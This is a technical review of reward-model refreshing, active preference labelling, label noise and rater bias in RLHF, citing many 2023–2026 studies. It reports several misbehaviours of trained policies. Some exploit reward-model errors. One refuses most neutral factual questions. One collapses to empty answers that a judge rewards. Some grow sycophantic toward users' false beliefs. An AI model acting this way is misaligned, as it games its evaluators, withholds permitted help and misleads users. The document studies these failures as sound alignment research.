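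Exact labels don't guarantee progress either. In *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) studied a policy that chooses points in a ten-dimensional space, where the true reward has one sharp peak. The reward model, a small neural network, trained on a buffer of 50 recent samples with exact rewards. Each round added five new samples, and the policy continued from its current position. Over 4,000 rounds, the policy moved towards the peak, then drifted away.

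This loop discarded old data and never restarted the policy, the two choices that did worst for Wolf and colleagues. The drift was most likely when the network was too small to represent the true reward, and a larger network often did much better. The straight-line reward model in the earlier length example had the same weakness, because fitting the new answers made its scores for the old ones less accurate.

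Gauthier and colleagues attribute the drift to ordinary training, which ignores how the policy's answers will change the reward model at the next refresh. Their method uses the last retraining to estimate where the reward model was overconfident, and lowers the scores of such answers. In a test on a language model with one billion parameters, an AI judge preferred the new method's answers in 242 comparisons and the standard method's in 201, and called 374 ties.

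### What the averages hide

Over the four rounds, the average proxy score and the average gold score came closer together. But two reward models can have the same average score and still score a few answers very differently. Suppose the gold model gives five of ten answers a score of 1 and the other five −1, while the proxy gives one answer a score of 3 and the other nine −1/3. Both sets of scores have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. At a pressure of 1, training on the proxy would make the answer it scored 3 28 times more common relative to each of the others.

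Wolf and colleagues therefore also compared the whole distribution of scores, using *maximum mean discrepancy*. They first rescale both sets of scores to an average of 0 and a variance of 1. They then give each pair of scores a similarity, which is close to 1 for nearby scores and close to 0 for distant ones. The measure adds the average similarity among gold scores to the average similarity among proxy scores, then subtracts twice the average similarity between gold and proxy scores, so it is zero when the two distributions are identical.

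In every round, the discrepancy fell at first and then rose again as the policy moved far from its starting point, most steeply in the first round. So even in later rounds, when the averages were closer together, the reward model's scores still had the wrong spread for answers far from the base policy's.

This measure can also miss errors, because it compares two collections of scores without checking which answer received which score. In the example above, a proxy that gave 1 to every answer the gold model scored at −1, and −1 to every answer it scored at 1, would have a discrepancy of about zero. A low value is therefore weak evidence that a reward model is good. In the fourth round, reward models fitted only to the latest data had a consistently low discrepancy, but the policies trained on all the data still earned higher gold scores.

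Averages can also hide changes on prompts that are rare in the test set. Wang and colleagues separately tested their policies on neutral factual questions. Before reinforcement learning, the two starting policies left 10% and 21% unanswered. After training against one of the proxies, they left 67% and 98% unanswered, usually explaining how to look up the answer instead. The average gold score on the usual prompts had only levelled off.

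### Which part of the error fresh data reduces

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, prove a bound that helps explain these results. The gap between a policy's average learned reward and its average true reward is at most:

coverage coefficient × √(mean squared error on the training distribution)

The coverage coefficient measures how far the policy has moved from the answers used to fit the reward model. Its square is the average, over the policy's answers, of each answer's probability under the policy divided by its probability in the reward model's training distribution. The coefficient is 1 if the two distributions are the same. The other factor measures the reward model's error on the kind of answers it was fitted to.

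In the length example, half of the trained policy's answers had 1,000 words. The reward model scored these nine points too high but was right about the others. Long answers were so rare under the base policy that the second factor is only 0.27. Multiplied by the coverage coefficient of 16.6, this gives a bound of 4.5 points, the same as the trained policy's real average error.

A refresh mainly changes the coverage coefficient. If the reward model trains only on the latest policy's answers, the coefficient for that policy falls to 1. If it trains on those answers plus three older batches of the same size, the coefficient is at most 2, because no answer can be more than four times as common under the policy as in the combined data. Keeping the old data therefore reduces coverage of the latest policy only slightly, and it preserves coverage of the earlier ones. The earlier coverage matters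 when training restarts from the base policy, because the new policy's first answers resemble those in the oldest batch. This is probably part of why keeping all the data and restarting the policy work well together.

Tang and colleagues also show that the coverage coefficient is at most the product of two factors, one for the prompts and one for the policy. New answers to the same prompts reduce only the policy factor. To reduce the prompt factor, developers have to collect labels on prompts closer to those users will send.

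The low coefficient applies only to the policy that wrote the latest answers. The next policy trains on the new reward model and may move to answers that no batch contains, which would raise the coefficient again. Wolf and colleagues note that reinforcement learning can turn a small change in the reward model into a large change in the policy, so the rounds are not guaranteed to converge. At their pressure of 10,000, a reward difference of 0.001 points between two answers would multiply the ratio of their probabilities by about 22,000 in the exact solution. Real training stops far short of that solution, but a policy can still find plenty to exploit in a nearly correct reward model.

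### A rater without bias

Fresh labels can also reduce the second factor of the bound, the reward model's error, as the model fits them better. But Tang and colleagues define this error against the true reward and note that developers usually can't observe it from comparisons. A bias that all raters share, such as the extra point for flattery, therefore remains even if a refresh brings the coverage coefficient down to 1.

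This error cannot occur in Wolf and colleagues' simulation, because the same gold model labels the answers and grades the results. The gold model was fitted to human comparisons, so it has probably absorbed some of the biases of the people who made them. If it overrates long answers, the experiment counts padding as an improvement. A narrower gap between proxy and gold would then partly reflect the proxy learning this bias more accurately.

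Wang and colleagues checked their gold score, the average of two reward models, against two AI judges from an unrelated model family. The judges agreed with it on 85% and 86% of pairs. The judges also make mistakes, so the disagreements don't measure the gold score's bias, but it could be biased.

The success of the later rounds is therefore evidence about fitting error when the rater applies the same standard in every round. The result can change when the error has a different source. In *Alignment Tampering* (2026), repeated rounds weakened an unwanted trait that came with good answers, but also lost some of the improvement in quality.

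## Choosing which answers to label

In most of the refreshes described so far, raters compared whatever answers the policy wrote. *Active learning* instead selects the comparisons that should improve the learned reward most. The main reason to try it is that labeling takes a lot of time. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, estimate that 100,000 comparisons at five minutes each would take one person about four years of full-time work.

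A common approach is to train several reward models, called an *ensemble*, and ask raters about the pairs on which the models' predictions differ most. Christiano and colleagues chose video clips in a similar way in 2017, which helped in about three quarters of their tasks. Gleave and Irving found no such benefit with a language model. Their program chose 4,096 comparisons from a large set that people had already labelled, each time taking the most promising of 16 random candidates. The resulting reward model was no more accurate than one trained on random comparisons. Disagreement within the ensemble also predicted error poorly, with a rank correlation of at most 0.36. Gleave and Irving suspected that the ensemble's models were too alike because they all started from the same language model.

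Two experiments from 2026 tried active learning on policies that were still training, and they came to opposite conclusions.

### A tenfold saving in labels

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) trained a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters. In place of human raters, it used a reward model built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and fitted to real human feedback. For each pair of answers, this reward model computed a Bradley-Terry probability, and the label was sampled from it, so the labels contained noise. The evaluation used the same reward model to compute the probability that the trained policy's answer would be preferred to the base policy's on 1,000 new prompts.

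The researchers compared four methods.

- **Offline training** collects every label on the base policy's answers, fits one reward model and trains the policy against it.
- **Periodic training** pauses after every 25,600 labels, fits a new reward model to all the labels so far and trains a new policy from the base policy.
- **Online training**, which goes back to the Atari agents, updates the current reward model and the current policy after every 64 labels.
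- **Information-directed exploration** is online training that also chooses which answers to compare.

In the online versions, the policy writes 16 answers to each prompt and the rater compares two of them. The reward model learns from that comparison and then scores all 16. The policy trains on the labelled pair and on the pair made up of the highest- and lowest-scoring answers. It also trains on 64 more prompts without labels, so each label affects many answers that the rater never saw.

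The training signal for an answer is the predicted probability that it beats the other answer in its pair, minus one half. If the reward model gives one answer an 80% chance of winning, that answer gets a signal of +0.3 and the other gets −0.3. With signals like these, earlier online methods improved for a while and then got sharply worse. Lowering the learning rate or going back to an earlier version of the policy limited the decline but gave weaker results.

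Asghari and colleagues prevented the collapse by adding a small positive number, an *affirmative nudge*, to every signal. With an invented nudge of 0.05, the two signals become +0.35 and −0.25. This probably helps because making a losing answer less likely makes other answers more likely without controlling which ones, and some of those may be nonsense. With the nudge, training favours answers that the policy already writes overall.

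Wolf and colleagues' simulation did not settle whether a policy that continues from its latest version can keep improving if refreshes are frequent enough. The DeepMind policy kept improving with a refresh after every 64 labels. Frequent refreshes alone were not enough, because online training still collapsed without the nudge.

To choose pairs, the researchers added an ensemble of 100 small networks to the reward model. All of them take the same internal features of the answer as input, so the ensemble adds less than 5% to the number of parameters. Each member's score is the sum of the outputs of two networks, one with fixed random parameters and one trained on the labels. Training makes the second network compensate for the first on familiar answers but not on unfamiliar ones, so the members' predictions differ on unfamiliar answers.

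Sixteen answers make 120 possible pairs. For each pair, every ensemble member predicts the probability that the rater will prefer one answer to the other, and the rater then labels the pair whose predictions have the greatest variance. For a prompt that asked whether a comment about water in food was positive or negative, the lowest-variance pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing. The highest-variance pair was "positive" and "Neutral.", which differ in meaning, so the reward model can learn from the rater's choice.

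With fewer than 20,000 labels, information-directed exploration matched offline training on 200,000. Asghari and colleagues also project a 1,000-fold gain at a million labels, which is an extrapolation. They fitted this curve to each method, where n is the number of labels and a and b are constants:

win rate = 1 − 0.5 × (n/a)^(−b)

The gain can grow from 10-fold at 20,000 labels to 1,000-fold at a million only if b is about 2.2 times as large for the new method as for offline training. If the true ratio were 1.9, the gain at a million labels would be about 340-fold. The projection also requires the offline curve to remain accurate up to a billion labels, which is 5,000 times the number of training prompts in the experiment.

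### Little gain over random pairs

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested active selection on four language models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters. The models were trained with *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO makes preferred answers more probable relative to rejected ones, measured against the base policy. The change in an answer's log probability from the base policy serves as an implied reward.

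The active method first picks the prompts on which the policy's answers are most varied, measured by the average negative log probability of several samples. It then picks the pairs of answers to those prompts with the largest gap in implied reward. The comparison method labels random pairs. Both methods use answers from the current policy and label the same number of pairs, and AI judges supply the labels.

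Random pairs led to a higher average win rate than active selection in 17 of the 27 combinations of task, judge and model. With GPT-5 as the judge and the largest policy, random pairs gave a win rate of 54.7% over the base policy, compared with 49.0% for active selection. Active selection also took 181 seconds for each cycle of selection and training, compared with 9 seconds for random pairs. The extra time is hard to justify when an AI judge supplies the labels, though it might matter less with expensive human experts.

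Oh and colleagues do suggest that active selection may stabilize the training of fragile models. They tested each policy on seven standard benchmarks to check whether training had damaged its general abilities. When they trained Gemma-2B to be harmless, random selection lowered its average score by 9.6 points with one judge and 12.4 with another, while active selection left it almost unchanged.

The full results make even this benefit doubtful. Llama-3.2-3B also lost 11.5 points on the same task with random selection and one of those judges. But on general instructions with that judge, it lost 9.4 points with active selection and none with random selection. Across all 27 combinations, the average score fell by more than nine points in six cases with random selection and in three with active selection. Each average covers only three runs, and the large spread within them suggests that a single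 failed run often accounts for the drop.

One of the Gemma failures also shows a limit of fresh labels. The policy's answers shrank from an average of 206 characters to zero, while its win rate with the judge rose above 70%. The judge apparently preferred empty answers to the base policy's answers. It labeled the policy's latest output throughout, but its new labels could only reinforce the empty answers.

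Active selection may have avoided this by skipping prompts to which the policy always gave the same empty answer. Because those answers don't vary, the first stage would leave the prompt out, and training would stop reinforcing the empty answer. If so, the benefit came from excluding some prompts, and a developer could get it more easily by checking for empty or repeated answers.

### Why the results differ

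| | Asghari and colleagues | Oh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What learns from the labels | A reward model, which then trains the policy | The policy itself |
| How the method chooses | Greatest variance in predicted preference | Most varied answers, then largest gap in implied reward |
| Main comparison | Offline training on the base policy's answers | Random pairs from the current policy |
| Labels per run | Up to 200,000 | At most 40,000 |

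Much of the contradiction comes from the different baselines. DeepMind's tenfold saving is for its full method relative to offline training, so it includes the gains from both online training and selection. The random baseline in Oh and colleagues' experiment was already online. The comparable DeepMind baseline is plain online training, in which the rater compares two answers chosen at random from the same 16.

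Asghari and colleagues conclude that online learning and selection each bring large gains, but they give a figure only for the two combined. Selection alone therefore probably contributes well below a tenfold gain. Their main comparison is also weak evidence about ordinary refreshes, because the periodic method has not yet made its first refresh at 20,000 labels and is still identical to offline training.

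The baselines can't fully explain the difference in results, since selection beat random pairs in one experiment and not in the other. The label budget is an unlikely explanation, because the DeepMind method was already ahead by 20,000 labels. Oh and colleagues suggest that modern language models learn so much before this stage that they need only small adjustments, which random pairs can provide. But the DeepMind policy was also a modern language model, and larger than any of theirs.

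A more likely reason is the separate reward model. An informative label can improve its scores for many other answers, and the policy then learns from those scores. DPO trains the policy directly on the labelled pairs, so a pair that resolves an uncertainty may still be a poor example to imitate, for instance if both answers are mediocre.

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for this. It tested many selection rules on the same prompts and used each resulting data set twice, once to train a policy directly with DPO and once to fit a reward model. Choosing the most uncertain pairs worked worse than random choice for the policy, raising its average benchmark score by 0.016 compared with 0.046. For the reward model, the two did about equally well, with gains of 0.297 for uncertain pairs and 0.278 for random ones, a difference small enough to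 be due to chance.

Rules that favoured a large predicted difference in quality did much better with DPO, gaining 0.120 to 0.127. Between 5,000 and 10,000 such pairs worked better than 60,000 random ones. Two differences in method may explain why this seems to conflict with the result of Oh and colleagues, who also selected for large gaps. Melikidze and colleagues drew answers from 30 different models, so a weak model's answer could be paired with a strong model's, and they predicted the gap with a separate ensemble. Oh and colleagues had only the current policy's answers, which are likely to be closer in quality, and used the policy's own implied rewards.

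A large implied gap means that training has already moved the policy strongly towards one of the two answers. In DPO, the strength of the update depends on how surprising the label is. If the implied rewards are equal, the strength is 0.5. If one answer leads by three points and the judge prefers it, the strength falls to 0.05. The method may therefore use many labels to confirm what the policy has already learned.

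Variance in predicted preference instead measures how much the ensemble members disagree about the probability that one answer beats another. Suppose half the members score the first answer five points above the second, and half score it nine points above. Despite the four-point difference, all of them predict that the first answer will win more than 99% of the time, so the variance is only about 0.00001. If half the members put the lead at one point and half at minus one, the predictions are 73% and 27%, and the variance is 0.05. The method selects this second pair for labeling, because the members disagree about which answer is better.

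Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, give a theoretical reason to prefer such pairs. If the aim is to predict every winner correctly, a wide range of possible score differences between two answers does not matter if the whole range favours the same answer. They propose labelling the pair whose range would have to shrink most before it favoured only one answer.

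In the paper's example, a learner must judge d unrelated pairs, all easy except one whose scores differ by a small amount ε. A method that looks only at the width of the ranges needs on the order of d/ε² labels, because it treats every pair like the hard one. The paper's method needs about d + 1/ε². For 100 pairs and a difference of 0.1, that is 200 labels instead of 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. The proof assumes that the labels follow one true preference function, so it doesn't cover raters with a shared bias.

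### Errors that selection misses

An ensemble can reveal an error only where its members disagree. For example, one member might predict a 0.1 chance that raters will prefer the first answer in a pair, while another predicts 0.9. The average is 0.5, both predictions are 0.4 away from it, and the variance is 0.4² = 0.16. The labels so far do not settle which answer raters prefer, so the method sends the pair to raters for labeling.

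Suppose raters compare an answer that flatters the user with a plain version of it. They would choose the flattering version 40% of the time if they judged only what served the user, but they actually choose it 60% of the time. All the members train on these choices and learn to predict 0.6. Their predictions have zero variance, so the method does not request a label. Another label from these raters would not help, because the members already predict the raters' choices correctly.

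Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, set out the mathematics. Suppose each of J judges makes an error with two independent parts, one that all the judges share and one of its own. Then:

variance of the average score's error = shared variance + individual variance / J

expected disagreement = individual variance × (J − 1) / J

With 100 judges and an individual error variance of 1, the variance of the average score's error is 0.01 if the judges share no error and 1.01 if their shared error also has a variance of 1. The expected disagreement is 0.99 whatever the shared error, so it can't be used to tell these cases apart.

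They also prove that no other calculation on the judges' scores can reveal it. Their argument is the same kind that Ferrara and colleagues used about raters' votes.

Detecting an error that the ensemble's members share therefore requires outside evidence, such as an exact check of a mathematical answer. Another learned judge is a weaker check because it also makes mistakes. Afrin and Shihab compared two learned judges from different model families. The judges' rankings had a correlation of 0.42 on maths problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where no exact check was available to show which judge was right.

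A larger ensemble does not solve the problem. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, studied policies trained on the average score of n reward models. As n grows, the true quality of the policy's answers approaches what training on the models' expected score would give. The gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so going from 25 models to 100 halves it. If the expected score contains a bonus for flattery, the policy ends up with the full effect of that bonus.

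Reward models fitted to the same comparisons can share errors that did not come from the raters, because the models can extrapolate from the data in the same wrong way. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues trained policies against ensembles of five reward models. The policies learned to exploit mistakes that all five models made, even when the five had been pretrained separately. In one case, every model gave a high score to a long-winded reply that did not answer the user, although its true score, as the researchers measured it, was low.

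With this kind of error, active selection can do worse than random choice. In the earlier length example, the reward model scored a 1,000-word answer seven points above a 300-word one. Suppose the members of an ensemble estimate that lead at five to nine points. They all then predict that raters will prefer the long answer more than 99% of the time, so active selection chooses other pairs to label. But raters prefer the long answer only 12% of the time. About half of the trained policy's answers had 1,000 words, so about half of all random pairs would have compared a long answer with a short one and exposed the mistake.

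The fixed random networks in the DeepMind ensemble should reduce this risk by making the members' predictions vary more on unfamiliar answers. They help only if some members then predict that the other answer will win. Developers can also set aside part of the labelling budget for random pairs, which would catch a confident mistake about length but not a bonus for flattery.

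## Random mistakes in the labels

Raters make accidental mistakes, such as misreading an answer or clicking the wrong button, however well developers choose the pairs. If the raters and the task stay the same, about the same share of labels will be wrong after a refresh as before. But random mistakes partly cancel out, so they distort the fitted reward less as labels accumulate. Developers lose this benefit if they discard the old comparisons when they refresh.

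### How flipped labels weaken a preference

Suppose raters who made no mistakes would choose answer A over answer B 80% of the time, and that accidents flip 25% of the labels. A then wins 65% of the recorded comparisons, because 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.65. For a flip rate e, the general formula is:

recorded preference = 0.5 + (1 − 2e) × (true preference − 0.5)

The share of labels favoring A falls from 80% to 65%, so most labels still favor A. Random flips reverse the order only if they affect more than half of the labels.

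The measured share also varies by chance. Its standard error, the typical size of that variation, is √(0.65 × 0.35 / n) for n labels. This is about 4.8 points for 100 labels and 0.5 points for 10,000, so 100 labels are usually enough to show that A is better. Close contests need far more. Putting a 55% preference three standard errors above an even split takes about 900 labels without flips and about 3,600 with 25% flips, which shrink the measured preference to 52.5%.

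In *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, Im and Li (2025) derive a similar rule for policies trained directly on comparisons, as in DPO. When good and bad examples are hard to separate, the number of labels needed at a flip rate e grows at least in proportion to 1/(1 − 2e)², ignoring logarithmic factors. By this rule, a flip rate of 25% multiplies the number by 4, 40% by 25, and 45% by 100. In tests on language models, accuracy held up at higher flip rates when a model's internal representations of the two kinds of example were further apart.

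Unlimited labels would remove the chance variation, but the preference would still look weaker than it is. In Bradley-Terry scores, the flips cut A's lead from 1.39 to 0.62, and the lead of an answer that raters prefer 99% of the time from 4.6 to 1.07. Training at a higher pressure can't fully compensate, because the flips shrink large leads more than small ones. A developer who knows the flip rate can reverse the formula to recover the original 0.8: (0.65 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.8.

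### Lucky scores

Random errors do more harm when training searches for the highest score. Suppose 100 answers are equally good, and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest-scoring answer will appear about 2.5 units better than it is, because its score has the largest upward error. With 10,000 answers, the overestimate grows to about 3.9 units.

Independent relabelling removes the inflation in the winner's score. The new error is unrelated to the old one, so the score falls by 2.5 units on average. If a developer averages the old and new scores, half of the inflation remains.

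Picking an answer that scored high by chance does no harm if all the answers are equally good. But if true quality and scoring error each have a standard deviation of 1, the highest-scoring of 100 answers will score 3.5 units above average while its true quality is only 1.8 above. Averaging four independent scores per answer raises the true quality of the chosen answer to 2.2 above average, close to the 2.5 that perfect scores would achieve.

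A reward model learns from features that many answers share, so it can learn to reward a feature that was in the preferred answers only by chance. Suppose 1,000 harmless features, such as particular opening phrases, make no difference to raters, and each appears in one of the two answers in 25 labelled pairs. By chance alone, about 22 of these features will be on the winning side at least 18 times. The reward model may learn to reward them, and the policy will then use them more.

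A refresh is well suited to correcting this error. The policy's new answers contain more of the lucky features, so the new labels cover the features on which the old ones were most misleading. If a feature won 18 of its first 25 comparisons and wins 50 of 100 new ones, its overall win rate drops from 72% to 54%.

### Experiments with corrupted labels

In 2023, Coste and colleagues repeated Gao and colleagues' simulation with 25% of the labels flipped, to imitate disagreement between raters. Two raters who each independently mislabel 25% of pairs agree on 62.5% of them, which is within the usual range for people.

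Coste and colleagues selected the best of up to 12,500 answers. With flipped labels, the gold score eventually fell as selection became stricter, a fall they found hard to observe with exact labels. Averaging the scores of five reward models did not prevent it, but taking the lowest score did, as did subtracting a penalty when the models disagreed. In reinforcement learning, both of these methods also needed a small KL penalty. Without either method, the KL penalty had to be 20 times as large to prevent overoptimisation, and this lowered the quality of the answers. The researchers never refreshed the reward models, and they left open whether ensembles would help as much with refreshed models.

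More labels can still help when many are wrong. Aouad and colleagues repeated their scaling experiment with labels drawn at random from Bradley-Terry probabilities, so that 33.6% of the 300,000 labels disagreed with the gold model's ranking. The best gold score still rose with the number of comparisons, along a curve similar to the original experiment's. This kind of noise is relatively mild because most of the mistakes fall on pairs that are close in quality. It also doesn't shrink the fitted differences in reward between responses, since Bradley-Terry fitting already accounts for it.

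Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared two kinds of corruption in *Beyond Binary Preferences*. Their labels run from −3 (the first answer is much worse) to +3 (it is much better). Their reward model learns *thresholds*, which mark how large a score difference each label represents. They corrupted part of the training data and measured accuracy on RewardBench, a set of clean comparisons.

| Labels corrupted | Accuracy after moving labels one level | Accuracy after replacing labels at random |
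|---|---|---|
| None | 0.843 | 0.843 |
| 25% | 0.828 | 0.804 |
| 50% | 0.829 | 0.757 |
| 75% | 0.808 | 0.722 |
| 100% | 0.846 | 0.532 |

Afsharrad and colleagues call the first kind "systematic shift noise," although each corrupted label moved up or down with equal probability, so the shift had no consistent direction. The noise could turn a slight preference into a tie or a tie into a slight preference, but it never reversed a winner by turning +1 into −1. That is enough to explain why it did so little harm, though the paper credits the learned thresholds with absorbing it.

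The experiment did not test a real systematic shift, which would move labels consistently towards one kind of answer. Thresholds could not offset a bonus for flattery, for example, because they are the same for every pair.

Replacing a label at random reverses a clear preference three times in seven, so replacing half of the labels reverses about 21% of clear preferences. The paper describes accuracy with 25% of labels replaced as matching the clean result, although accuracy was 3.9 points lower. Part of that drop may be chance, because the results for shifted labels vary by almost as much without any trend.

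Training on tasks with checkable answers is similarly tolerant of random errors. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies of automatic checkers and concluded that random errors mostly slow learning, while errors that the policy can learn to trigger do more damage. In one study they cite, flipping the rewards on 40% of questions lowered a Qwen model's final maths score only from 75.9% to 72.0%, but a Llama model collapsed when 30% were flipped.

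Memorisation may explain some of these differences. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that a Llama model learned corrupted maths answers almost as quickly as correct ones. Random mistakes cancel out only when a model learns patterns across many examples, so a model that memorises each label separately learns the mistakes too.

### Mistakes that depend on the prompt

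Averaging can fail if some prompts cause more mistakes than others. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) models a flip rate that depends on the content and on the pair of answers. Suppose raters misread difficult tax questions so often that 70% of those labels are flipped. An 80% preference for the correct answer becomes a 38% preference. With 10,000 of these labels, the reward model would favor the wrong answer with high confidence. Because the mistakes on these prompts consistently favor the wrong answer, they act as rater bias even if carelessness causes them.

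The overall flip rate can hide this problem. If tax questions make up 10% of the prompts and the flip rate is 10% on all the others, the overall rate is only 16%.

When raters judge one answer at a time, much lower error rates can reverse a ranking. Suppose 70% of users like answer A and 60% like answer B, but 30% of the likes for A are wrongly recorded as dislikes. A's recorded approval falls to 49%, so B appears better. More ratings with the same error rate would only make the wrong ranking look more certain.

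Estimates of label noise in real data vary widely. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) used software to flag suspicious labels in five public data sets. It flagged between 1.4% and 47.8% of the labels, depending on the data set, including 39% in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. The flagged labels are not confirmed mistakes, and some may accurately record unusual preferences.

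### What a small clean set adds

Noisy ratings alone can't show which answers have unreliable ratings. A recorded approval of 49% could mean a true approval of 70% with many lost likes, or a true approval of 49% with no mistakes. Some of the same researchers therefore developed a four-step method that uses a small set of trusted ratings. In *CleanRM*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) suggest collecting these ratings through expert checks or repeated labelling.

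1. A small network estimates two error rates for each answer, the chance that a true like became a dislike and the chance of the reverse.
2. These estimates turn each recorded rating into a corrected one. With a 30% chance of losing a like and no false likes, a recorded like counts as 1 / 0.7, or about 1.43, and a dislike as 0. At 49% recorded approval, the average is 0.7, the true value.
3. The network adjusts its estimates so that the corrected ratings match the trusted ratings of answers with similar text.
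4. The reward model trains on all the noisy ratings, with its loss corrected for the estimated error rates.

Pan and colleagues kept 5% of three data sets clean and added simulated errors to the rest, at rates that differed between answers. They measured how much of the variation in clean test ratings each reward model explained. A score of 1 is perfect, and a negative score means the model did worse than always predicting the average.

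| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| CleanRM with one error rate for all answers | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.689 |
| Best rival without clean ratings | 0.286 | 0.458 | 0.769 |
| Best rival with clean ratings | 0.291 | 0.470 | 0.771 |
| CleanRM | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

Estimating separate error rates made a large difference, especially on HelpSteer. It is less clear how much the clean ratings helped, because the best method without them did nearly as well as the best rival that used them. Policies trained against CleanRM's reward models also scored higher on three safety benchmarks.

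The proof that the corrected loss is unbiased assumes that the estimated error rates are correct. CleanRM also works only on ratings of single answers, so developers would have to change it to use it on the comparisons common in RLHF.

### Disagreement that is not a mistake

Some disagreement comes from differences in what people want. Pan and colleagues give an example in which one response offers practical help and the other offers empathy and reassurance. They acknowledge that both are appropriate and that neither quality always matters more. But they treat practical help as the true preference in this case, so they count a rater's preference for reassurance as noise.

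Suppose 60% of people want practical help and 40% want reassurance. Collecting more labels will measure this split more accurately but won't remove it. If a developer treats the 40% as flipped labels, the corrected share of people who want practical help is (0.6 − 0.4) / (1 − 0.8) = 1, or everyone. Using a clean set doesn't solve this problem, because whoever supplies its ratings decides which preference counts as correct.

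Even without such a correction, training can nearly eliminate the answers the minority prefers. A 60% majority prefers practical answers, so their Bradley-Terry score is 0.41 higher than that of reassuring ones. If the base policy writes both kinds equally often, training at a pressure of 10 makes practical answers 58 times as common as reassuring ones.

Asking the same raters to judge the same answers again later can help distinguish mistakes from values. A rater who clicked the wrong button will probably choose differently the second time, while one who picked an answer because it was reassuring will probably pick it again.

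### Relabelling old pairs or labelling new ones

A developer with a fixed budget can collect several labels for each pair or label more pairs once each. If each label has a 25% chance of being wrong and three raters independently judge the same pair, their majority choice is wrong 15.6% of the time. By the (1 − 2e)² rule, this makes the pair about 1.9 times as informative as a pair with one label, but it takes three times as many labels. Labeling three different pairs once each would provide more information and cover more answers. In Aouad and colleagues' experiment, each pair had one label, and the mistakes averaged out across pairs.

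Relabelling is more useful when one particular result matters, such as a suspiciously high score. It can also supply the trusted ratings for a method like CleanRM, or show which prompts confuse raters. It works best if the new mistakes are independent of the old ones, but AI judges often make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading AI judges together provide only about as much information as two independent votes.

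New pairs can also add little if nobody checks their quality. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that adding 12 million unchecked pairs barely improved a reward model, while adding checked pairs improved it steadily. A reward model with 8 billion parameters, trained on only 290,000 pairs from the checked data, beat the previous best open model with 70 billion. People fully verified fewer than 500,000 pairs, and automatic methods handled the rest. A likely explanation for the poor result with unchecked pairs is that many of their errors were in the same direction, since 12 million pairs should have averaged out many random, independent mistakes.

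## Raters who favour agreement

A sycophantic AI system tells users what they want to hear, for instance by agreeing with a false belief. The problem became widely known in April 2025 with the GPT-4o update. Unlike random label errors, raters' consistent preference for agreement does not average out as labels accumulate.

### What raters reward

Much of the early evidence comes from Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They took 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data and had GPT-4 judge the two responses in each on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more polite or closer to the user's beliefs. A simple statistical model using these features predicted the rater's choice correctly in 71.3% of new comparisons, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

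Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which response raters preferred. But raters also rewarded truthfulness, and no single feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points.

An effect of that size matters most when the true answer and the agreeable answer conflict. Sharma and colleagues tested this with prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions, and scored possible replies with the reward model used to train Claude 2. A persuasive reply that endorsed the misconception scored higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the persuasive reply, but on the hardest misconceptions they scored lower 45% of the time. Each persuasive reply was the best of 4,096 attempts, so ordinary sycophantic replies would presumably outscore corrections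 less often.

Fresh labels can repair this only if people choose better than the reward model does. Sharma and colleagues showed the persuasive replies and the explained corrections to crowd-workers, who had not written the prompts and could not look anything up. The workers usually chose the correction, but did so less often as the misconceptions got harder. More labels from them would therefore correct some of the reward model's mistakes and reinforce others. Some of the workers' errors may have come from not knowing the facts rather than from liking agreement.

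Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, looked at three sets of human preference data and checked whether the user's claim deserved agreement. In Anthropic's data, the preferred response was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a margin of 10.6 points. The margin was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote on answers to their own prompts. It was only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which collected judgements in five countries to study differences in values. The preference for agreement was often strongest where agreement was appropriate.

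The data sets differed more on false claims about morals and relationships. Raters favoured the more agreeable response by 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in Anthropic's data, but in Community Alignment they slightly favoured the less agreeable one, by 2.3 points. The responses also differed between data sets, so differences between raters may not explain the whole gap. Still, the range suggests that a developer may gain more by changing who judges and what they judge than by buying more labels from the same source.

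Bhattacharjee and colleagues also point out that a data set full of true claims can teach a reward model to reward agreement in general, even if raters reward it only when it is deserved. That would be an extrapolation error, and new comparisons on prompts with false claims could correct it.

### How training amplifies a small preference

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training makes a policy more sycophantic. They consider prompts that convey a false belief and divide the answers into those that agree with it and those that correct it. If training reaches the exact solution described earlier, then:

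change in agreement rate = covariance of agreement and exp(pressure × reward) / Z

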